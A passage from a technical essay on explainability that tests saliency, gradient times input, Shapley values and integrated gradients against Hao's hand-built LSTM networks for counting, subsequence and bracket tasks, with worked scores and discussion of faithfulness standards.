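The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$. The c never changes the earnings, so its value is 0 and we can leave it out. Six orders remain:

| Order of joining | Symbol that completes ab |
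|---|---|
| first a, second a, b | b |
| second a, first a, b | b |
| first a, b, second a | b |
| second a, b, first a | b |
| b, first a, second a | first a |
| b, second a, first a | second a |

The b gets 4/6, or 2/3, and each a gets 1/6. This is a reasonable compromise because the a's get some credit as evidence, but less than the b, since either a can substitute for the other. We can't tell from the scores alone why the a's get less because, as Jumelet and Zuidema point out, a single feature's score combines what the feature does alone with what it does in combination with others.

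The same calculation works for a network's logit. In the counter network, the weights give a True logit of 0.540 for aacb, which divides into 0.091 for each a, 0 for the c and 0.358 for the b. Deleting symbols gives the same result here as replacing them with zero vectors.

In the subsequence automaton network, however, a zero vector erases the past, so the True logit stays at 0.642 only if the second a, the c and the b are all present. Those three symbols get 0.214 each and the first a gets nothing. The c, irrelevant on every reading above, gets as much credit as the b. The formula is the same, so the difference comes entirely from how each network responds to an absent symbol. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the choice of how to represent absence as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

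Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for four symbols, which form only 16 groups, but the number of groups doubles with each extra symbol. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact values can be computed in polynomial time for weighted automata when reference symbols replace the absent ones. These automata process a string by multiplying one matrix per symbol. The problem is intractable in general for recurrent networks with ReLU units, even with one fixed reference input.

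The nine-state automaton for the subsequence task is a simple weighted automaton. One could add a blank symbol that leaves the state unchanged, so that replacing a symbol with a blank has the same effect as deleting it. That would provide exact reference scores for long strings without running the LSTM.

### Which output the heatmap explains

A heatmap can explain the logit of any class, including one that the network did not choose. In the counting network and the subsequence counter network, the False logit is a constant, so its heatmap should be all zeros even when the network answers False. This follows from an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues adopt, which requires a score of zero for any variable that the function does not depend on. To find out why the network answered False, one should look at the heatmap for True, because the True logit stayed below the constant.

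The automaton network's False logit does depend on the input. It is 0.642 for aacc and 0 for the all-zero baseline, so completeness requires scores that add up to 0.642. But aacc contains none of the listed subsequences, and Hao's rule would give every symbol a score of zero. No method can satisfy both requirements, so Hao's rule for this task only makes sense for the True logit.

The stack network's logits for `)` and `]` are exact negatives of each other, so evidence for one is equally strong evidence against the other. This is presumably why Hao ignores the sign in the bracket rule.

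### Judging by the function or by the mechanism

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model works, rather than just sounding convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to test faithfulness through proxies because they cannot directly observe a model's decision process. They can observe this process in hand-built networks, but they still have to choose whether to compare the heatmap with the network's input-output function or with its internal steps.

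Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a heatmap should depend only on the function a network computes. Attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, and that description doesn't mention the implementation. Training can also reach different weights that compute the same function, and they consider it undesirable for heatmaps to differ because of this. Their axiom of implementation invariance therefore requires identical scores for any two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. The axiom is still a standard requirement, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that a new attribution method satisfies it.

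The axiom does not require identical heatmaps for Hao's two subsequence networks, because their logits differ even where their answers agree.

Recent definitions make the functional standard testable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) require that the scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within some tolerance (agreement), and that training has prepared the model for those interventions (validity). They argue that gradients fail agreement because gradients measure the effects of tiny changes, while users usually care about the effect of removing a feature. Replacing a word with a zero vector fails validity if the model never saw such inputs in training.

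Agreement is hard to satisfy even for the tiny counter network. Deleting one a from aacb lowers the True logit by 0.008, but deleting both lowers it by 0.540. If the predicted effect of deleting several symbols is the sum of their scores, no pair of scores for the a's can fit all these effects. The best choice, about 0.18 each, is still wrong by about 0.17 in every case. A sum of separate scores cannot represent the fact that the a's are interchangeable.

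Common functional tests can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two of these tests are comprehensiveness, which measures how far the model's score falls when we delete the highlighted symbols, and sufficiency, which measures how much of the score remains when we keep only those symbols.

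In the counter network, for example, the True logit for aabb is 0.836. Suppose one explanation highlights both b's and another highlights one a and one b. Deleting both b's lowers the logit to 0, while deleting one a and one b lowers it only to 0.533, so the first explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. The second scores better on sufficiency, because keeping only the b's gives 0 and keeping ab gives 0.533. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. In their view, one has to decide what an explanation is meant to show before testing it, and justify that choice by how the explanation will be used.

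The argument for judging heatmaps against the model's mechanism starts from the fact that behaviour does not determine structure. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two models that compute the same function through different internal structures, and treats this as the usual case in machine learning. An explanation that is supposed to reveal how a model reached its answer should distinguish the two.

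*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate values also match. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires an explanation to have enough detail to reconstruct what each component it explains computes.

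A heatmap cannot meet these definitions because it has one number per symbol and no intermediate values. At best, it can be consistent with a mechanism. Even a complete record of the internal steps does not by itself determine a heatmap. In an example from Cuartas Granada and colleagues, an automaton reads bbbbb and reaches an accepting state after two symbols, which suggests that the first two b's explain the answer. Yet the automaton accepts any five-symbol string with a b in the third position, whatever the other four symbols are.

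Identifying the mechanism can also be a problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem that, under mild assumptions, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, if any mapping from the algorithm's variables to the network's is allowed. This matters less for hand-built networks, because the designer chose the mapping.

Earlier tests often did not separate the two standards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many of them relied on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Hao's two subsequence networks are a counterexample. A test based on this assumption would reject any method whose heatmaps differ between the two networks, even if the difference were accurate.

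Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against using human-provided labels as the correct explanation, because such labels reflect what people think the model *should* do. Hao's rule for the subsequence task is open to a similar objection, because it comes from the task and is the same for both networks.

The function seems the better standard for deciding whether a heatmap is wrong, if one states which output the heatmap explains and what counts as absence. One needs the mechanism to find out why the heatmap is wrong.

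### Verdicts that depend on the choice

Several of Hao's results look like failures under one standard and accurate reports under the other. In the following table, a symbol counts as relevant under the functional standard if deleting it changes the answer. Under the mechanistic standard, it counts if it supplies a value that the output reads, but not if it only opens or closes gates.

| Network and string | Scores for the chosen class | By the function | By the mechanism |
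|---|---|---|---|
| Subsequence counter, acb | Relevance propagation credits only the b | Wrong: deleting the a also changes the answer | Right: only the b raises counter 5 |
| Subsequence automaton, acba | Saliency, gradient times input and relevance propagation credit only the last a | Wrong: the last a belongs to no listed pair | Right: only the last symbol writes to the final memory |
| Stack, `[([]` | Relevance propagation also gives the first bracket a smaller, negative score | Wrong: deleting that bracket leaves the answer unchanged | Right: it enters the sum that selects the new top item |

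This version of the mechanistic standard is narrow. In acb, the a opens the gate that lets the b count, so a fuller account of the mechanism would credit both symbols, as an account based on the function does. The acba case is a stronger reason not to rely on the narrow version, because highlighting only the last a shows which symbol wrote to the memory last but not why the string is True.

For aacb in the counter network, whether a heatmap is correct depends on what "relevant" means. Occlusion and gradient times input assign relevance to the b and almost none to the a's. That is correct if "relevant" means that deleting the symbol alone changes the answer, but Hao counts it as a failure because both a's are part of the evidence.

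Other failures don't depend on these choices. Saliency gives every symbol a total score of zero in the counting task, although every symbol changes the counter and the True logit. In the bracket task, all three gradient-based methods give zeros throughout, even though the matching bracket determines the answer and its value is stored in the network's memory.

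## Saliency and gradient times input

Saliency and gradient times input both start from the derivative of a logit with respect to each entry of the input. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, computes all these derivatives in one backward pass, so both methods are cheap. Hao uses the derivative itself as the saliency score, and multiplies it by the entry's value for gradient times input:

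$$
R^{\mathrm{sal}}_{t,i} = \frac{\partial \hat y_c}{\partial x_{t,i}}, \qquad
R^{\mathrm{G\times I}}_{t,i} = x_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial \hat y_c}{\partial x_{t,i}}
$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input turns a rate of change into an estimated amount of change. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear function.

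Each row of a one-hot input contains a single 1, so a symbol's gradient times input is the derivative for that entry, as *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) points out. Saliency adds up the derivatives for all the entries in the row, including those of symbols that do not occur at that position, so it measures how fast the logit would change if every entry increased by the same tiny amount.

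### Scores on the counting network

The scores below, like the earlier intermediate values, follow from Hao's published weights. The counting network's True logit is $\hat y = \tanh(c_T)$, where $c_T$ is the sum of the cell inputs $\tanh(u(x_{t,a} - x_{t,b}))$. By the chain rule, the derivatives at every position are

$$
\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_{t,a}} = (1-\hat y^2)(1-v^2)\,u, \qquad
\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_{t,b}} = -(1-\hat y^2)(1-v^2)\,u
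$$

For aaabb, the first of these is $0.814 \times 0.786 \times 0.5 = 0.320$. Gradient times input therefore gives 0.32 to each a and −0.32 to each b, regardless of position, as Hao expects. Only gradient times input and integrated gradients fully matched expectations on any task in the study, and both did so only on this one.

The sizes of the scores are less informative than their pattern. They add up to 0.32 while the logit is 0.432, so gradient times input does not satisfy completeness. The gap widens as the count grows. In aaaaa each a gets 0.015, for a total of 0.076, although the logit is 0.981. These scores are small because the final tanh is nearly flat at a count of five, so a slightly larger or smaller count would hardly change the output. A string with strong evidence for True can therefore have a pale heatmap, which means colours are not comparable between strings.

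Saliency gives every symbol $0.320 - 0.320 = 0$. The terms cancel in the same way for every string, because adding equal amounts of a and b never changes the counter.

### The effect of summing signed derivatives

Most earlier work on saliency discarded the signs before combining the derivatives. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel of a colour image by the largest absolute derivative among its colour channels. They wanted the pixels where the smallest change, in either direction, would affect the class score most. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, also used absolute values when applying saliency to sentences. Arras and colleagues squared the derivatives, as mentioned earlier.

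On aaabb these choices give the following scores:

| How the derivatives are combined | Each a | Each b |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum (Hao's saliency) | 0 | 0 |
| Largest absolute value (Simonyan and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Sum of squares (Arras and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Product with the input, then signed sum (gradient times input) | 0.32 | −0.32 |

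All three unsigned versions correctly show that every symbol has the same influence, though they cannot distinguish an a from a b. Saliency's failure on the counting task therefore comes from summing the derivatives, which themselves contain the right information.

The choice also matters in trained networks. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied the planted-word protocol described earlier to bidirectional LSTMs. They averaged the signed derivatives instead of adding them, which ranks the words in the same order. On short film reviews, a planted word received the highest score in 96% of cases with absolute values and 28% with the signed average. On longer reviews, the figures were 100% and 25%.

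However, the order reversed on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, where the signed average found the planted word in 59% of cases and the absolute values in 29%. Bastings and colleagues do not explain this reversal. Each of their figures comes from a single training run. Gradient times input found the single planted word every time on all three datasets.

*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2020) compared the same options on LSTMs that classified artificial medical records. The records combined sentences from real patient notes, and a fixed rule labelled a record septic if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation without negating them. In one network, the signed sum recovered 33.5% of the words the rule used, the squared derivatives 38.2% and gradient times input 50.2%. Gradient times input was also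 best in the other networks tested. The first network's accuracy was 92%, so the labelling rule only approximates what it uses.

These LSTMs represent each word by an embedding, a vector of learned numbers, rather than a one-hot vector. This gives another reason to distrust the signed sum, which depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating all the embeddings and adjusting the network's input weights to match would not change the network's outputs, the sum of squares, or gradient times input, but it would generally change the signed sum.

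Gradient times input avoids this because the dot product of the gradient and a word's embedding equals the derivative with respect to the word's one-hot entry. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014) obtains the dot product by taking the derivative with respect to the word itself.

There is still no standard choice. *GBC* (2026) measures how strongly one AI agent's output influences another's, using either the sum of absolute derivatives or gradient times input. Either score can be combined over tokens by taking the mean or the maximum.

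### Through the gate of the subsequence counter network

In the subsequence counter network, an early symbol matters because it opens a gate for a later one. On acb, the b raises counter 5 directly, so the derivative for it is short:

$$
(1-h_5^2)\; i_5\; (1-v^2)\,u = 0.716 \times 0.982 \times 0.444 = 0.313
$$

The a raises counter 1, which helps open the gate of counter 5, and the derivative has a factor for each link in this chain:

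$$
\underbrace{(1-h_5^2)}_{0.716}\;\underbrace{v}_{0.604}\;\underbrace{2m\,\sigma'(4.0)}_{1.74}\;\underbrace{(1-h_1^2)}_{0.708}\;\underbrace{(1-v^2)\,u}_{0.444} = 0.237
$$

The middle factor belongs to the gate, whose slope is only 0.0174 but is multiplied by the recurrent weight of $2m = 100$. The c gets 0 because the gate of counter 6 is shut when the c arrives, and the gate that the c opens, that of counter 7, only helps a d. Gradient times input therefore gives 0.24 to the a, 0 to the c and 0.31 to the b, as Hao expects.

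This success depends on the gate being slightly less than fully open. In aacb, the two a's raise $h_1$ to 0.836, so the gate receives 33.6 instead of 4.0. The slope there is about $2.5 \times 10^{-15}$. Even after the slope is multiplied by 100, each a scores only about $10^{-14}$, while the b still scores 0.31.

Gate saturation is the direct cause of the zeros. Hao explains them by the fact that removing one a does not destroy the subsequence, but gradient times input also gives a near-zero score when removing an a does destroy it. If $u$ were 0.8 instead of 0.7, the only a in acb would score 0.004, although removing it would make the string False.

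Saliency gives a different picture because it also counts the symbols that are not there. This table shows the derivatives of the True logit for each symbol at each position of acb, rounded to two decimals:

| Symbol read | For a | For b | For c | For d | Saliency | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| c | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

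The irrelevant c gets more than three times the score of the a. The c's score comes entirely from the effect of adding other symbols at its position. A small amount of a would open the gate further, and a small amount of b would complete ab. Similarly, most of the last position's score comes from the effect of adding a small amount of d there, which would complete cd.

Hao observes that saliency generally gives higher scores to symbols near the end of the string. This happens because each symbol can open another gate, so later positions offer more ways to complete a pair. In the table, the gates of counters 5 to 7 are all shut at the first position. Taking absolute values would not help here, because none of the derivatives is negative, and squaring them would still rank the c above the a.

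The effect is clearest on a string without any pair. For the True logit on aacc, gradient times input correctly gives zeros, but saliency gives 0, 0.69, 0.70 and 1.39. The last c scores highest because either a b or a d there would complete a pair. Saliency could help someone find where an added symbol would change the answer, but it misstates what the string's own symbols contributed. In Hao's ablation test, it did worse than random scores on this network.

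### Only the last symbol in the automaton network

Each step back along the cell state multiplies the derivative by the forget gate, which is always shut in the subsequence automaton network. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) attributes the fading of saliency over time in trained LSTMs to the same multiplication by the forget gate.

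The hidden state is the only other route, and it leads through the input gates. When a b completes the pair in acb, the gate of the accepting unit receives 14.2, where the sigmoid's slope is about $7 \times 10^{-7}$. After multiplication by the recurrent weight of 100 and the remaining factors, each step back in time shrinks the derivative to about 0.00003 of its previous size. The scores for gradient times input are then

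$$
\text{a: } 2 \times 10^{-10}, \qquad \text{c: } 8 \times 10^{-6}, \qquad \text{b: } 0.247
$$

The last symbol avoids this because it supplies the cell input directly, and that part of the network is not saturated at $u = 1$. Its score is $(1 - 0.642^2)(1 - 0.762^2) = 0.247$.

In acba, the final a gets this score even though the automaton reached its accepting state one symbol earlier. Replacing that a with any other symbol would leave the True logit at 0.642. A zero vector in the last position would erase the network's state, so the score reflects the presence of a symbol there, regardless of which symbol it is.

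Saliency assigns a score of 3.25 to the final `a`. The three absent symbols contribute 1 each, because any of them would also keep the automaton in its accepting state and their tanh units are at the steepest point. The saliency map looks more conclusive than the gradient times input map, but it has the same fault.

### Zeros throughout the stack network

Hao attributes the stack network's all-zero gradient heatmaps to saturation of the cell inputs. The input to the top unit's tanh is $m$ times a weighted sum to which an opening bracket contributes $\pm 2^k$. Whenever the stack is not empty after the current symbol, this input has a magnitude of at least $1.5m$. Even if $m$ were only 10, the slope of the tanh would be about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. The large constant pushes the tanh's output close to 1 or −1, where its derivative is almost zero. The network's gates are saturated too, so they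 don't pass a usable gradient either.

The same weights imply two exceptions, neither of which affects the strings Hao displays. After `()`, the stack is empty and the top unit receives exactly 0, where the tanh is steepest. At the last position, the derivative of the logit for `)` is then $2^k m$ with respect to an opening round bracket and $-2^k m$ with respect to an opening square one. Saliency is zero only because these two derivatives cancel, and gradient times input is zero because neither bracket is present at that position. Under Simonyan and colleagues' rule, the last symbol would get a very large score, $2^k m$.

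The other exception is the None logit when a bracket opens on an empty stack, as in the one-symbol string `(`. The unit that records whether the stack is empty also receives exactly 0 here. Gradient times input gives the bracket a score of $-2m$, although replacing it with a zero vector would change the logit by only 0.762. With a large $m$, the derivative is almost always far too small and occasionally far too large, because the network behaves like a set of switches and the slope of a switch poorly predicts the effect of flipping it.

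### What to check in a gradient heatmap

Anyone interpreting a gradient heatmap should first find out how the software combines the derivatives of a symbol's features. The raw derivatives show whether a zero score comes from cancellation, as it does in the counting network. For one-hot inputs, it also helps to separate the derivative for the symbol that is present from those for absent symbols, because in the string acb the c's score comes entirely from the absent symbols.

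The next step is to examine the gates on the same input that the heatmap explains, because a gate's slope can change with the input. One gate of the subsequence counter network has a usable slope on acb and almost no slope on aacb. The slope alone can mislead because the weights multiply it, as they do for the a in acb.

An all-zero heatmap can be correct or misleading. The zeros are correct for the counting network's False logit, which is constant. In the stack network, the heatmap for `)` on `[([]` is also all zeros, but replacing the round bracket with a square one changes that logit from 0.762 to −0.762, because the function is flat around the input and changes sharply further away. Replacing symbols and rerunning the network will often distinguish the two cases. Several symbols may need to be replaced at once, since either a in aacb can substitute for the other.

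Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a trained network. Their simple recurrent network, which had no LSTM gates, classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but its saliency map assigned no importance to the first clause. The network classified the second clause alone as positive with high confidence, so the first clause must have determined the negative label. They concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear networks.

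*Not Just a Black Box* makes the same point about units that output zero for any negative input. Such a unit has a slope of zero when it is off, but being off can still affect the answer. The paper proposes a method called DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference input, since that difference can be large even where the slope is zero.

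## Integrated gradients

Saliency and gradient times input use only the slope at the input itself. Integrated gradients also collects the slopes on the way there from a baseline. For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a logit $F$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of entry $i$ as

$$
R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha
$$

With Hao's baseline of zeros, the input at point $\alpha$ is $\alpha x$. Halfway along the path, the vector for every a in the string is (0.5, 0, 0, 0), half its original value.

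Software replaces the integral with a sum over $n$ evenly spaced points:

$$
R_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{j}{n}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}
$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that integrated gradients with a single step and a zero baseline is gradient times input. The number of steps matters a great deal for Hao's networks.

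### Completeness and implementation invariance

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Write $g(\alpha)$ for the logit at point $\alpha$ of the path. Its slope is the sum of the integrands for all entries, each multiplied by the distance $x_i - x'_i$. Integrating that slope from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the logit, so

$$
\sum_i R_i = g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')
$$

Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance because its formula depends on the network only through the derivatives of $F$, and two networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives, whatever their weights.

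Any path from the baseline to the input would give a method with both properties. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight path because it is the only one that always treats symmetric inputs equally. Two inputs get the same score if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have the same value as each other in both the input and the baseline.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two along the path. Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

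### An exact solution for the counting network

The counting network is simple enough to solve the integral by hand. Suppose a string has $k$ more a's than b's. At point $\alpha$ each a adds $\tanh(u\alpha)$ to the cell state and each b subtracts it, so the True logit is $\tanh(k\tanh(u\alpha))$. Substituting $w = \tanh(u\alpha)$ gives the score of each a:

$$
R_a = \int_0^{v} \big(1 - \tanh^2(kw)\big)\,dw = \frac{\tanh(kv)}{k}, \qquad v = \tanh(u)
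$$

Each b gets the same score with a minus sign. If $k = 0$, the integrand is 1 and each a gets $v$.

For aaabb, integrated gradients assigns 0.432 to each a and −0.432 to each b. The scores add up to 0.432, which is the True logit. This is the pattern Hao expects, and here integrated gradients also gets the sizes right, unlike gradient times input.

The improvement is larger for aaaaa, where each a gets 0.196 instead of 0.015. The scores still shrink as the number of a's grows, because the logit cannot exceed 1 and is divided among them. Colours are therefore not quite comparable between strings, even with a complete method.

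### How the subsequence counter network divides the credit

In the subsequence counter network, the a in acb or accb opens the gate of counter 5 for the b. Write $s = u\alpha$ for the strength of the cell input at point $\alpha$. The gate and the logit are then

$$
p(s) = \sigma\big(50(2\tanh(\tanh s) - 1)\big), \qquad F(s) = \tanh\big(p(s)\tanh s\big)
$$

The gate stays shut until $s$ reaches about 0.617, the threshold found earlier for $u$, and goes from 10% to 90% open within an interval of about 0.08. The logit jumps from nearly 0 to roughly 0.5 in that interval. Integrated gradients attributes the jump to the a, since the a opens the gate. It attributes the growth afterwards to the b, when the b's step becomes larger.

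At Hao's usual $u = 0.7$, the path ends soon after the gate opens. The exact scores, computed from the weights, are 0.488 for the a, 0 for each c and 0.045 for the b. The a scores about eleven times as high as the b, although deleting either one makes the string False. Their Shapley values would be 0.27 each. As in the $\min$ example, both symbols are necessary, but one is the bottleneck along the path.

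Deleting the b lowers the logit by 0.533, twelve times the b's score, so a complete set of scores may not predict what happens when someone changes the input. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a general theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that an attribution method that is both complete and linear can, in some cases, do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input.

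Integrated gradients does much better than gradient times input on aacb, where the gate is saturated at the end of the path. With two a's, the gate opens earlier, at about $s = 0.28$, but the path still passes through that point. Each a gets 0.13, the c gets 0 and the b gets 0.27. These scores meet Hao's requirement that both a's and the b count as relevant.

### The sweep over u

Hao tested how saturation affects the three gradient-based methods by computing heatmaps for accb with values of $u$ from 0.6 to 64. A larger $u$ pushes the cell inputs further into the flat part of the tanh. The networks all give the same answers except the one with $u = 0.6$, which misclassifies accb.

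Because of the network's weights, gradient times input gives every symbol a score near zero by $u = 8$. The b's score, for example, falls from 0.31 at $u = 0.7$ to about 0.000002 at $u = 8$. Saliency includes the derivatives for absent symbols, so three of its four scores grow without limit as $u$ increases. From $u = 8$ upwards, the a's score is about 0, and the scores for the other three symbols are about $0.42u$, $1.42u$ and $u$, in order.

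Integrated gradients still gives scores at $u = 64$, but they differ between $u = 8$, 16 and 64. Hao concludes that implementation invariance fails in practice, although it has been proved for these methods.

The axiom doesn't strictly apply to this comparison, because Hao's networks agree on proper strings but not on fractional inputs. If every symbol of accb has 5% of its usual strength, the True logit is almost 0 in the network with $u = 8$ and 0.76 in the one with $u = 64$. Gradient times input can therefore give the two networks different scores without violating the axiom.

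Integrated gradients should nevertheless give them almost the same scores. After the substitution $s = u\alpha$, the exact scores for accb are

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_a &= \int_0^{u} \big(1 - F(s)^2\big)\tanh(s)\,p'(s)\,ds\\
R_b &= \int_0^{u} \big(1 - F(s)^2\big)\,p(s)\,\big(1-\tanh^2 s\big)\,ds
\end{aligned}
$$

The integrals depend on $u$ only through their upper limit. Both integrands are almost zero by $s = 8$, so extending the integrals to 16 or 64 adds less than a millionth. The exact scores are 0.495 for the a and 0.266 for the b at all three values of $u$.

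*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) states the general principle that moving along a fixed path on a different schedule leaves the exact integral unchanged, so any change in the scores comes from using a finite number of steps. Raising $u$ from 8 to 64 is such a change of schedule, because the network passes through the same values eight times as fast and then stays almost constant for the rest of the path.

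The finite sum is easily thrown off by such a path. With $n$ steps, neighbouring points are $u/n$ apart in $s$, while the gate opens within about 0.08. The following table compares the exact scores for accb with sums of 50 and 100 steps, all computed from Hao's weights:

| $u$ | True logit | Exact: a, b | 50 steps: a, b | 100 steps: a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.49, 0.04 | 0.49, 0.05 | 0.49, 0.05 |
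| 8 | 0.76 | 0.50, 0.27 | 0.69, 0.28 | 0.45, 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.50, 0.27 | 1.38, 0.32 | 0.69, 0.28 |
| 64 | 0.76 | 0.50, 0.27 | 0.00, 0.19 | 2.76, 0.40 |

At $u = 64$, the first of 50 points is at $s = 1.28$, where the gate is already fully open, so the sum misses the switch and assigns a score of zero to the $a$. With 100 points, the first is at $s = 0.64$, where the gate is still opening quickly. The sum applies this steep slope over an interval of 0.64 and assigns the $a$ more than five times its exact score.

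Hao does not report the number of steps, but coarse integration probably caused the differences, because the exact scores agree and sums with a typical number of steps disagree in the same way. Keeping the a's score within 5% takes about 130 steps at $u = 8$ and about 1,050 at $u = 64$.

A completeness check would have revealed the problem. The 50-step scores add up to 0.97, 1.70 and 0.19 for the three large values of $u$, when they should add up to 0.76 each time.

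### Weakened inputs in the automaton network

In Hao's tests, integrated gradients produces erratic heatmaps for the subsequence automaton network, mostly because of how the network behaves on inputs interpolated between the baseline and the actual input.

The active unit passes on the automaton's state only if its hidden value is above 0.5. With $u = 1$, this value is $\tanh(\tanh\alpha)$ at point $\alpha$, which is below 0.5 when $\alpha < 0.617$. The input gate biases alone then determine the next active unit, as they do at the start of a string. The network therefore processes every symbol as if it were the first in the string for about the first 60% of the path. No single symbol completes a pair, so the True logit stays near 0.

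On acb, the network starts to work properly at about $\alpha = 0.67$, where the logit jumps from 0 to about 0.53. The a and the c share the credit for this jump because both have to be strong enough to pass the state on. The b gets credit only for the logit's growth after the jump. The exact scores, computed from the weights, are about 0.37 for the a, 0.15 for the c and 0.12 for the b.

The irrelevant c thus gets more credit than the b that completes the pair. Unlike the errors in the sweep over $u$, this error would remain with any number of steps. The c does matter compared with a zero vector, which would erase the automaton's state, but the attribution would mislead someone who wants to know why acb is True.

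Numerical errors may make the heatmaps worse. In a longer string, each gate opens only after the one before it, and the switches become narrower. On accb, the three gates in the chain open over about 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01 of the integration path. A sum with 50 steps has points 0.02 apart, so it can miss most of the last switch. The resulting scores for accb add up to only about 0.25, although the True logit is 0.642.

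### Blank heatmaps on the stack network

Hao's integrated gradients heatmaps for the bracket task are blank, but the exact scores cannot all be zero. For `[([]`, the logit for `)` is 0.762 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the four brackets' scores have to add up to the difference, 0.762.

The simplest case is the one-symbol string `(`, whose only bracket must get the entire 0.762. At point $\alpha$, the top unit's cell input is $\tanh(2^k m\alpha)$. If $m = 50$ and the stack has room for three brackets, this is $\tanh(400\alpha)$, which is nearly 1 by $\alpha = 0.01$. The first point of a 50-step sum is at 0.02, where the slope is already close to zero, so the bracket's score is only about 0.000002. Even with 300 steps, the score is only 0.18. Reducing the error below 5% takes more than 5,000 steps.

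Saturation therefore causes the blank heatmaps, as Hao says, but only because the sample points in the numerical sum miss the narrow region where the network is not saturated. The exact integral includes that region.

### How many steps to use

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. For an LSTM translation system they needed 100 to 1,000, because the network was highly nonlinear. They advise checking that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, and using more steps if they don't. The library InterpretDL and the example code in Keras' *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* both use 50 steps by default, which is too few for Hao's saturated networks.

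Recent studies of trained networks differ widely in how many integration steps they needed. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), an image network's completeness error was below 1% with eight steps, the fewest tested, and negligible with 64. Language models seem to need more. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps and found that Falcon, Llama and Mistral models converged at around 500. A Qwen model converged more slowly and varied more, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it.

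The right number of points can also vary within one model. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of language models, compares prompts with 128 reference inputs. Its final calculation uses 512 points for 123 of the references and 2,048 for the other five.

Adding steps can increase the error at first. For a smooth function, the error of this kind of sum roughly halves when the number of steps doubles, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports that rate for its own variant of the method. On accb at $u = 64$, however, going from 50 to 100 steps increases the completeness error from 0.57 to 2.40. The error shrinks reliably only once the points are close enough together to capture how the gate opens.

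*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness error equals the numerical error of the integral for the whole output. The completeness error is therefore a good check on the total, but it misses errors that cancel, as when one symbol's score is too high and another's is too low by the same amount. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, adds a second check by correlating the scores from $n$ steps with those from $2n$.

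Each check can miss errors that the other finds, so both are worth doing. On the stack network, for example, the bracket in `(` gets almost no attribution with either 50 or 100 steps, and only the completeness check shows that 0.76 is missing.

### What the baseline means

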